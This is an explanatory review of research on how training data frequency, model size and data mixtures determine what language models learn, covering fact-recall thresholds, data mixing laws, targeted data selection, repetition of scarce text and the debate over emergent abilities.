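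The 25th web pattern is worth 4 points, slightly more than a biography, and the 26th is worth 3.85, slightly less. A model with 25 units of capacity therefore does best by storing 25 web patterns and no biographies. With 35 units, it should store the same 25 patterns and all ten biographies. If the developer doubles the share of biographies, each is worth 7.8 points, more than any web pattern after the 12th. The table gives the best choice at several capacities, ignoring the small reduction in web text.

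| Capacity of the model | Biographies stored | Biographies stored after doubling their share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 0 | 0 |
| 17 units | 0 | 5 |
| 25 units | 0 | 10 |
| 30 units | 5 | 10 |
| 35 units | 10 | 10 |

Both experimental thresholds appear in the table. Recall goes from none of the biographies to all of them over a modest range of model sizes (down a column) and when the mixing ratio doubles (across the row for 25 units). The change is abrupt because all the biographies have the same value and so become worth storing at the same point. Longer training makes no difference because it increases exposure to biographies and web patterns alike, leaving their relative values unchanged.

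Gu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a learner that always makes the best use of its capacity. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, reach a similar conclusion from a separate theory, in which a model first learns common patterns of syntax and then facts in order of frequency. A fact rarer than the cutoff for the model's size stays unlearned however long training lasts.

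Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of text rather than solving a knapsack problem directly. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how these adjustments could produce the same result. They trained simple networks on a mixture of common and rare tasks, withheld one rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, and then reintroduced it in a concentrated batch. Narrow networks learned something about the rare task from each concentrated batch but lost it when training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept more of what they learned and could build on it when the task next appeared.

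Their explanation is that a large network soon learns the common tasks so well that they produce only weak adjustments, which no longer overwrite the rare one. They also derive the width at which a network can hold on to a feature of a rare task:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \min\{N : \mu_N \le \pi\lambda\}$$

Here *N* is the width of the network, π is the frequency of the rare task, λ is how much the feature matters to that task, and μ_N is the value of the least useful common feature that the network has room for. As in the knapsack, the rare feature has to be worth at least as much as the common feature it would displace. The proof covers only simple linear networks.

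### How the threshold falls as models grow

A larger model has already stored the more valuable web patterns, so a rare fact has less to compete with. The basic scaling law gives an estimate of how much less. If the loss on web text contains a term *A*/*N*ᵃ, where *N* is now the number of parameters, then adding one parameter lowers the loss by about *aA*/*N*ᵃ⁺¹. The benefit of storing a fact is proportional to its frequency *f*, meaning its share of the training data. The fact becomes worth storing when the two benefits are equal. When the web text makes up nearly all of the data, this gives a threshold frequency of

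$$f^{*} \propto \frac{1}{N^{a+1}}$$

This assumes that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. The exponent is the same whether the constant is 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 and measured 1.152. A model ten times larger should therefore have a threshold about 19 times lower by the prediction, or 14 times lower by the measurement. (The corrected Chinchilla constant, *a* = 0.3478, would give 22.) The agreement is fairly close for a theory of ideal learners, and in both cases the threshold falls by a larger factor than the model grows.

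Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters learns a fact only if it appears at least 1,400 times in a certain corpus. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus would need about 100 appearances by the measured exponent and 73 by the predicted one. A 100-billion-parameter model would need about 7 and 4, respectively. The ratio between the two estimates grows with model size. The formula may also fail at such low counts because a handful of appearances may not be enough, even for a model with plenty of room. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000, even without competition from web text.

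### Simple skills

Slope problems help test whether the threshold applies only to memorised facts, because a model can solve them by learning a procedure. Gu and colleagues mixed slope calculations into web text and again found that small models, or models trained on too small a share of these examples, failed almost completely, while performance rose sharply past a threshold. They saw similar behaviour on a task that involves finding the largest of several numbers. The capacity argument also applies here if a procedure takes up room in the model, although the bits in a procedure are harder to count than those in a birth date.

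Difficulty matters as well as frequency. Huang and colleagues inserted completely new tasks at controlled frequencies into the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. A forecaster therefore cannot apply the threshold measured for slopes to, say, integration.

There is also a simpler kind of minimum, which a model can reach with more training. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) trained BabyBERTa, a very small language model, on an artificial rule for moving words around in a sentence. The model needed thousands of example sentences to learn a rule that infants pick up from fewer than ten. But training on 4,000 sentences ten times over worked about as well as training on 10,000 sentences four times, so performance depended on the total number of exposures. Reinforcement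 learning may also have a minimum, since some experiments suggest that it needs about 1% exposure to a type of problem during pretraining.

### Real facts have many different frequencies

If each model has a frequency cutoff, the smooth log-linear relation between document counts and accuracy needs an explanation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests that it arises because a test of real knowledge covers facts of very different frequencies. As models grow, the cutoff drops to include rarer facts, and the average score rises gradually. The smooth curves that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references are compatible with this explanation, but also with each fact being learned gradually, because an average score cannot distinguish between the two.

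*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how accurately a deployed model recalled individual records of scientific papers and compared its accuracy with the papers' citation counts. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from inventing plausible details to recalling real ones, and above 1,248 it reproduced the records almost word for word. Between those points, accuracy rose with citations but varied widely. Because the transition spans a 14-fold range of citation counts, a forecast based on a single cutoff would be wrong about many of the papers in between. Citations are also only a rough guide to how often a record appeared in the training data.

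Gu and colleagues made a similar check with PopQA, a set of questions about real people, places and works that uses Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity needed fell roughly as a power law in model size. This suggests that the scaling also holds beyond artificial biographies, though popularity is again a stand-in for frequency in the training data.

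At least one experiment with invented facts found no dead zone. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted fictional facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models and measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose fastest over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. This is consistent with the capacity argument if the facts were already above the threshold for a model of that size, but it is hard to be sure without repeating the experiment on much smaller models.

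### A zero score from a small model

Developers often test a new source of data by adding some of it to the training mixture of a small, cheap model, but this can lead them to reject data that a larger model could learn from. Suppose a specialised collection makes up 1% of the mixture and a 100-million-parameter model learns nothing from it. If the threshold ratio for that model is 5%, the measured exponent implies a threshold of about 0.35% for a 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model could therefore learn most of the collection from the same mixture.

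A zero score from a small model is weak evidence about a large one. It also doesn't measure how far the small model is below its threshold, because any model well below or just below the threshold scores about zero. A better test would raise the mixing ratio until the small model starts to learn, repeat this at several model sizes, and extrapolate the thresholds to the large model. That would require more training runs, and the extrapolation would depend on an exponent that researchers have measured in few settings.

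Small models are more reliable for some other purposes. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed two data sources in different proportions and found that the ranking of the mixtures by validation loss barely changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. This need not conflict with the threshold results, because validation loss on broad text averages over a huge number of patterns, most of them common. A model can learn a few hundred thousand rare facts without changing that average much. It is harder to predict whether a model will learn a particular item. *Position* (2026) lists predicting which specific passages a large model will memorise as an open problem, and notes that an earlier attempt using smaller and partly trained models was not accurate enough.

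### Getting rare knowledge above the threshold

Gu and colleagues tested two ways to help a small model learn from a collection without increasing the collection's share of the data. One is to delete part of the collection at random. If half the biographies are removed and the mixing ratio stays the same, each remaining biography appears twice as often. In the knapsack example, a model with 25 units stores none of the ten biographies. If the developer removes five, the other five are worth 7.8 points each and the model stores all of them, so recall of the original ten rises from zero to 50%.

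The other method is to rewrite the facts more compactly. If a biography takes 100 tokens and a shorter version takes 20, each fact can appear five times as often in the same number of tokens. Both methods raised the number of facts that models learned at low mixing ratios, as the theory predicts.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) also found that removing data can improve recall, in *Cram Less to Fit More*. When the training data contained more information than a model could hold, the model's accuracy on facts fell below what its capacity allowed, and the gap was larger when some facts were much more common than others. They propose using the training loss to choose which data to keep, so that the model has fewer facts to learn.

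Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from junk data by putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. At 100 exposures, this cut the loss of useful knowledge from 20-fold to 2-fold. The capacity argument does not explain the improvement, because a marker doesn't change how often a fact appears or how much room it takes up. Part of the harm from mixing must therefore come from how the model learns, and a threshold measured on unlabelled data may be higher than necessary.

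Deleting facts has a drawback when the same data will later train a larger model. A model above the threshold could have learned the whole collection, but it cannot recall biographies that the developer removed to help a smaller one.

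## Can the effect of a data mixture be calculated in advance?

Yes, researchers can predict how a mixture will affect average loss on a broad kind of text. They train a few dozen models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to predict the loss for an untried mixture, to within about 2% in the best cases. That is usually accurate enough to choose a good mixture. The method is less useful for forecasting when a model will solve a task, because benchmark accuracy is harder to predict than loss, and because the best mixture changes as models grow and good data run short.

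### Fitting a formula to small runs

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing a mixture as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture, and the outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out text. Every step of the outer search needs a complete training run, so the search is impractical for a large model. Many developers therefore follow a simple rule, such as sampling each source in proportion to its size. The alternative is to train proxy models, which are small models that take little compute to train, and fit a formula to their losses.

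A standard formula is the exponential law of Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), from *Data Mixing Laws*:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_{j} t_{ij} h_j\right)$$

*L*ᵢ is the loss on held-out text from domain *i*, such as code, and *h*ⱼ is the share of the training data that comes from domain *j*. The constant *c*ᵢ is the part of the loss that the mixture does not affect, and *k*ᵢ sets the size of the part that it does affect. The constant *t*ᵢⱼ measures how text from domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*, and a negative value means that more of *j* lowers that loss. The constants hold for one model size and one length of training.

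As an invented example, suppose a developer trains three small models on mixtures of web text and code, with 0%, 20% and 40% code. The loss on code is 2.00, 1.60 and 1.36, so the second drop, 0.24, is 60% of the first, 0.40. An exponential curve keeps the same ratio over equal steps, so the next drop should be 60% of 0.24, or about 0.14. If the pattern continued forever, the loss would approach a floor of 1.00. Meanwhile, the loss on web text rises from 2.50 to 2.54 and then 2.62, so the second rise is twice the first.

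| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (trained) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 20% (trained) | 1.60 | 2.54 | 2.07 |
| 40% (trained) | 1.36 | 2.62 | 1.99 |
| 48% (predicted) | 1.29 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| 60% (predicted) | 1.22 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| 80% (predicted) | 1.13 | 3.10 | 2.11 |

In the law, the code loss has *c* = 1.00, *k* = 1.00 and *t* = −2.55 for the share of code, while the web loss has *c* = 2.46, *k* = 0.04 and *t* = 3.47 for the share of code. The *t* for the share of web text can be set to zero in both cases, because the two shares add up to 1 and only the difference between their effects matters.

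A developer who cares equally about both losses should use about 48% code, a mixture that none of the three runs used. Anything from 40% to 60% gives an average loss within about 0.02 of the best. But with three runs and three constants per domain, the curve fits perfectly whether or not the law is true, so a real project needs extra runs to test it.

### Formulas that include model size

Shukor, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, joined a mixture term to the basic scaling law. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give their additive law as

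$$L_i = E_i + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_{ij} h_j^{\gamma_{ij}}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*C*ᵢⱼ measures how much domain *j* helps with domain *i*, and γᵢⱼ measures how that benefit changes as the share of *j* grows. The last two terms are the usual penalties for finite model size *N* and finite training data *D*. Because the mixture appears only in its own term, the best mixture under this law is the same at every scale. Shukor and colleagues also proposed a joint law in which *A* and *B* depend on the mixture too, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

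*RegMix*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), uses ordinary regression to predict the loss from each domain's share of the training data. They fitted the regression to results from 512 models of only 1 million parameters each. The simplest version is linear, meaning that each extra percentage point of code has the same effect however much code there already is. A linear version always predicts the lowest loss when all the data comes from one domain, so a version built from decision trees is more realistic.

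Dai and Zheng compared these methods on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens in a different mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. They fitted each formula to some of the models and tested it on the others.

| Method | Fitted constants | Average error on held-out mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential law | 323 | 7.0% |
| RegMix | decision trees | 6.5% |
| Additive law | 595 | 2.2% |
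| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 51 | 2.1% |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity and noise | 85 | 1.5% |

The 7.0% error probably understates the exponential law's accuracy. Its average error in loss units was 0.059, close to the additive law's 0.052, so its errors must have been mostly in domains where the loss was already low. The comparison also involves only one model size, so it tests how well each formula predicts the loss of untried mixtures at that size, which is easier than predicting the loss of a larger model.

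### Why the formulas work

Dai and Zheng explain the results with the same idea as the knapsack model of invented biographies, which is that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most. They assume that each domain consists of a few common skills, such as basic grammar, that it shares with other domains, and many rare skills that belong to it alone. A model learns the skills of domain *i* in order of frequency up to a cutoff *x*ᵢ, and the skills beyond the cutoff add *c*ᵢ/*x*ᵢᵇ to its loss.

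If two domains differ only in their shares of the data, and *b* = 1, the model does best to divide its capacity in proportion to the square roots of those shares. Suppose web text makes up 80% of the data and code 20%, and the model has capacity for 300 rare skills. It should learn 200 from web text and 100 from code. If the developer raises code to 50%, each domain gets 150. The loss on web text rises because code takes up some of the capacity that web text had used, even if nothing in the code contradicts the web text. The average loss still changes smoothly, as average scores on real facts do, because different skills cross their thresholds at different points.

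In practice, the best training mixture often differs from the mixture the developer cares about, which capacity alone cannot explain. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second penalty, *A*ᵢ/(*Dh*ᵢ)ᵃ, which falls as the model trains on more examples from the domain. A hard domain needs more examples to reach a given accuracy, so its share of the training data should be larger than its share of the mixture the developer cares about.

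To test whether this account holds for larger models, they used models with 122 million parameters to calculate the best mixture for a model with 1 billion. That mixture gave the same loss as one from the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to models of many sizes, including 1 billion parameters. It also beat the mixture that was best at 122 million parameters. This is good evidence that the best mixture moves with scale in a predictable direction. However, the mathematical derivation is for a linear model, and the theory covers loss on the training domains, not performance on tasks.

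### From loss to benchmark accuracy

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* goes one step further, from mixture to loss and then to accuracy. Its loss formula also comes from dividing up a model's capacity:

$$L = C + \sum_{i} \frac{K_i}{s_i^{\alpha_i} N^{\beta_i}}$$

The sum runs over hidden components of the data, such as factual recall or reasoning, that need not match the labels on the datasets. Five components gave the best predictions. *s*ᵢ is the share of component *i* in the whole training mixture, which depends on how much of that component each dataset contains. *C*, *K*ᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ are fitted constants. Since *s*ᵢ and *N* appear in the same term, the effect of changing the mixture depends on model size.

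The team had seen such an effect when training models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and reference material. For mathematics, the improvement from the smallest model to the largest was 2.4 times the improvement from the smallest to the middle one. For reference material, it was 4.3 times. The best mixture therefore contains more reference material and less mathematics and code as the model grows.

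A second formula turns losses into accuracy on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{accuracy}_b = C_b + \frac{A_b}{1 + \exp(\mathbf{k}_b \cdot \mathbf{L} + B_b)}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that runs from *C*_b, the score of a very weak model, to *C*_b + *A*_b, the score of a very strong one. **L** is a list of losses on different validation sets, and **k**_b lists their weights. A single loss would not be enough, because a benchmark such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, tests both knowledge and reasoning.

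Suppose, to simplify, that a single loss *L* is enough to predict accuracy, and that accuracy is 25% + 70%/(1 + exp(10(*L* − 2))). A loss of 2.2 gives 33%, a loss of 2.0 gives 60% and a loss of 1.8 gives 87%. Near a loss of 2.0, a 2% error in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 7 percentage points. An error acceptable for choosing a mixture can therefore matter a lot when predicting whether a model will pass a fixed score.

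The team fitted the accuracy formula to 80 checkpoints and tested it on 20 others, using 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They report low errors on all 14. This test is easier than forecasting because the 20 checkpoints came from the same collection of model sizes and training steps as the other 80. An accurate fit also required more than 200 validation sets, so the formula had more weights for each benchmark than there were checkpoints to fit them to. There is a separate dispute about whether formulas of this kind are reliable in general.

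In a harder test, the team fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token) and used it to choose a mid-training mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active). The resulting model scored 53.2% on a weighted average of seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% using Shukor and colleagues' approach and 51.9% using the exponential law. The best of many mixtures that people had designed and tried on the large model itself scored 49.6%.

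The gain over hand design is substantial, but the lead over the other formulas is small and uneven. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the mixture from Shukor and colleagues' approach scored higher, 39.9% to 37.2%. The experiment shows that the law can pick a good mixture for a model with eight times as many active parameters, but not that it could have predicted the 53.2% result.

The law is also meant only for small changes in the mixture. To fit it, the team raised or lowered the share of each of five domains by only a fifth of its usual value, and the derivation assumes that the shares of the hidden components change little. A developer could not rely on it to predict the effect of tripling the share of mathematics.

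### Choosing data to match a task

The most direct evidence that training data change the scale at which a task becomes solvable comes from experiments that select individual documents. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 models on documents chosen because they resembled benchmark questions, with training compute ranging from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs.

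They converted a sample of 10 million web documents, and each benchmark question, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then ranked the documents by similarity to each question and kept each document's best rank across all the questions. The team trained a simple program to recognise the top tenth of the sample by this rank, ran it over the entire collection, and usually kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the test sets used to score the models.

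They measured the benefit as a compute multiplier, where 2 means that a model reaches the same score with half the training computation. Targeting ten common benchmarks gave a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered data, and of 1.8 to 2.8 over the best existing filters. These figures are averages, and the multiplier varied widely between tasks. The last column below gives the model size that would match a 9.1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter.

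| Benchmark | Subject | Compute multiplier over unfiltered data | Matching model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4 | 2.8 billion |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 9.5 | 3.0 billion |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 5.2 | 4.0 billion |
| WebQuestions | Facts about people and places | 2.8 | 5.5 billion |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.8 | 6.8 billion |

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that data selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. A filter can find the textbooks and explanations that contain school science, but it helps little with pronouns, which appear in almost every document.

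The effect was even clearer when the team chose data to target one benchmark at a time, always training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. With data chosen to resemble MMLU, the model answered 53.0% of MMLU questions correctly. With data chosen to resemble LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it answered 26.2% of MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. TriviaQA scores ranged from 15.6% to 48.8% depending on the target benchmark. The model size and number of tokens alone would not have been enough to predict whether the model would score well above guessing on MMLU.

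The improvement came with lower scores on other tasks. The team trained models for ten times as long and tested them on 39 other benchmarks. The model whose data targeted the ten common benchmarks averaged 44.2% on these 39, below the 46.3% of a model trained on conventionally filtered data. Targeting the 39 instead gave 46.4% on them and 65.0% on the common ten, about the same as the conventional filter's 64.8%. Targeting this more diverse set therefore did not harm performance on tasks outside it.

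Removing documents that overlapped with the test sets changed the average score by only 0.2 points, and targeting the test questions themselves worked no better than targeting the training questions. Both results suggest that leaked test questions do not explain the advantage. The experiments covered only English, and the team did not check whether the advantage lasts through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

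Strict selection also becomes less useful as models grow. Keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best at about 10²⁰ FLOPs, and keeping the top 10% worked best at around 10²². According to the fitted curves, keeping 30% would be best at 10²³. A compute multiplier measured with one fixed filter may therefore not apply to much larger models.

### When small runs point to the wrong data

Developers often skip the formulas and compare two corpora by training a small model on each. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 25 corpora in *DataDecide*. Comparing corpora at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. None of the methods they tried for extrapolating from several sizes did better with the same amount of computation. Comparing corpora on small models does not show how well the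 larger model will perform.

Developers can remove the cause of some of the errors. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, trained models on a mixture of web text and WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with only 117 million tokens. Their full training run used 3.74 billion tokens. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the mixture that gave the lowest loss on other WikiText articles was 15% WikiText, so the training run went through the collection nearly five times.

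A trial one-sixteenth as long as the full run gave a completely different answer. With only 232 million training tokens, the best choice was to train on WikiText alone, which meant going through the collection only twice. In the full run, the same mixture would mean going through it 32 times. The trial was misleading because it changed both the length of training and the number of repetitions.

A developer can fix this by shrinking the collection in proportion to the training run. If the trial uses a sixteenth of the WikiText articles, a 15% share again means about five repetitions. This reduced the error in the predicted share from 85 percentage points to 10. A developer could also get close by running several longer trials with the full collection and extrapolating, but two such trials use 19% of the full run's tokens and four use 94%, compared with 6% for the single trial with the smaller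 collection.

The repair made the prediction worse for a model with 30 million parameters, which needed about 24 repetitions to learn the collection and had too little text to learn from once the team cut the collection down. A single trial was not enough when two collections were scarce instead of one. Zhou and colleagues ran most configurations only once, although their main differences are far larger than the variation they found when they repeated a few.

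### Limited supplies of data

The exponential and additive laws contain no term for the amount of text that exists. A developer who wants 10% mathematics in a 10-trillion-token corpus needs a trillion tokens of it, and must repeat some of the text if less than that is available. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 training runs on this problem, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The runs mixed plentiful English web text with limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics and other material.

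If a mixture contains a share *h* of the scarce text, the model reads that text *r* = *hD*/*D*ₛ times, where *D*ₛ is the number of different scarce tokens. Sedova and colleagues count the value of the repeated text as

$$D_{\text{repeated}} = D_s\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The constant *r*₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If *r*₁ were 10, training on a text 5 times would be worth 4.3 times as much as training on it once, 20 times would be worth 9.5 times as much, and 50 times only 10.9 times as much. The complete law adds the fresh web text to this total and includes a penalty for giving the scarce source a larger share.

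An earlier rule of thumb allowed about four repetitions, but it came from experiments that repeated all of the training data. In a mixture, the model also keeps seeing fresh text, and Sedova and colleagues found that 15 to 20 repetitions of the scarce part could be best. Beyond the best number, the model begins to memorise the scarce text, and its loss on new text of the same kind, such as German, goes up. Zhou and colleagues found a lower best number for their largest model, probably because they trained it on only about 3 tokens per parameter. Their smallest model was trained on about 125 tokens per parameter, close to the 100 that Sedova and colleagues used, and did best with about 24 repetitions.

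Sedova and colleagues found that their law for choosing a data mixture wasted fewer training tokens when it accounted for repetition. They compared the mixture that each formula gave with the best one in their experiments, and calculated the percentage of training tokens wasted by using the formula's mixture. The median was 26% for their law and 88% for a version that treated repeated text as new.

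Their law predicts the loss of larger models much less accurately than it predicts loss later in training. Fitted to the first half of training, it explained 95% of the variation in loss in the second half for German and 88% for mathematics. Fitted to the smaller models, it explained 65% and 73% of the variation for the largest. The version that ignored repetition explained 59% and 71%, so accounting for repetition helped only a little in predicting larger models, which is the prediction a forecaster most needs.

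A developer who is short of excellent text can also accept slightly worse text. In one of these experiments, training on the best 1% of a web corpus gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, because the model trained on the same text so many times, while the best 10% gave a loss of 2.33. Scarcity is therefore another reason to filter less strictly in long training runs.

### What code does for other tasks

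A mixture formula needs to account for how training on one domain affects performance on another, and code is the best-studied case. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with 374 million parameters on English web text and varying amounts of code. In one set of experiments, code replaced some of the English, with the total fixed at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all the English and added up to an equal amount of code. They trained five models for each mixture and tested them on tasks that involve no programming.

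Code helped with tasks that have a formal structure. One was to translate English sentences into logical expressions, including sentences with structures the model had not seen during fine-tuning. On the harder examples in the simpler of two versions of this task, the fitted trend rose by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. The models had become better at working out who did what to whom. They were not simply making fewer mistakes with brackets, because the share of answers with matching brackets hardly changed.

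Multiple-choice arithmetic improved as well, and more so for longer numbers. When code replaced English, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. With only two sources, the exponential law for a single domain cannot produce a peak, because its curve only rises or only falls. A sum of two such curves can produce one, as the average column in the invented example shows. Arithmetic questions written in English may depend on two components, one that improves with more code and one that worsens as English is removed. If so, a forecaster should not assign a benchmark to a single domain.

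More code lowered accuracy on other tasks, namely general knowledge, finding the meaning that several words share, and turning active sentences into passive ones. On the active-to-passive task, models with added code also did worse than models given the same amount of extra English, even though both had seen all the original English text.

For the multiple-choice tasks with the total fixed, adding code had no statistically significant effect on the average trend, but it made the trends more varied and improved the upper quarter of them. Mizrahi and colleagues found similarly uneven effects when they selected web documents that resembled particular sources. Documents similar to those on the code-sharing site GitHub lowered the average on their ten common benchmarks from 56.0% to 52.3%, while documents similar to a set of generated mathematics problems raised it to 60.4%, even though most of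 the benchmarks have little to do with mathematics.

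## Are sudden jumps in ability real?

Some sudden jumps are real, and others come from the way researchers score the test. On a test that only scores the final answer, a model that gets slightly better at every step of a long calculation can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. In a real jump, the model acquires a skill within a short stretch of training. Validation loss can fall smoothly in both cases, so it gives little warning of either. The scale at which a jump appears also depends heavily on the training data.

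### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some point and then rises well above it. They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

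"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects dozens of examples of sudden jumps from published results. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it below 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, models trained with around 10²² FLOPs did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

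Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute, later scored above chance without the design changes they had proposed. As with rare facts, the smaller model's failure was a poor guide to how the larger one would perform.

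The threshold for a task can vary between models, as Wei and colleagues point out. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM's training data contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, which may be part of the reason, but the models differed in other ways too.

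### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most models whose ability seemed to jump had improved smoothly, and that the scoring produced the jump. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If each step is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

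| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily down the table, but the share of fully correct answers barely rises at first and then climbs quickly. A model in the top row would probably score zero on a 100-question test, the same as a model that knew nothing about the subject.

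Schaeffer and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size *N*, and the answer is *T* tokens long, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{T} = \exp\left(-T\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

where *c* and *a* are constants. If *a* is 0.5, a model needs four times as many parameters to halve its loss per token, and about 48 times as many to raise *p* from 0.7 to 0.95. That is a gradual change, but it can look abrupt when a family contains few models. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. With *a* = 0.5, the 26-fold step between the two largest would be enough to raise accuracy on a ten-token answer from 3% to 50%, with no model in between to show the rise.

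They tested the argument by having these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size when only a perfect answer counted. When they instead counted how many tokens of the same answers would need correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models were sometimes right.

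They then found that two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or nothing. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tests use these methods. They also found more direct evidence: the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when the team rescored the answers with the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability the model put on each option.

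This explanation is convincing for long sums. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, but the GPT-3 results had roughly the predicted shape.

### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were at chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where errors don't build up over a long answer. They also couldn't predict from the smooth loss where the score would start to rise.

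In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in ability as pretraining loss fell, rather than as model size grew. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, for up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

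The turning point on MMLU and C-Eval remained when the team switched to continuous scores, including the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% gets a perfect 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, though neither model uses anything in the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model passed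 the equivalent level in the rescored results, but this depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the numbers.

Loss on the correct answer can mislead in the same way. It may fall only because the model assigns a higher probability to all four options.

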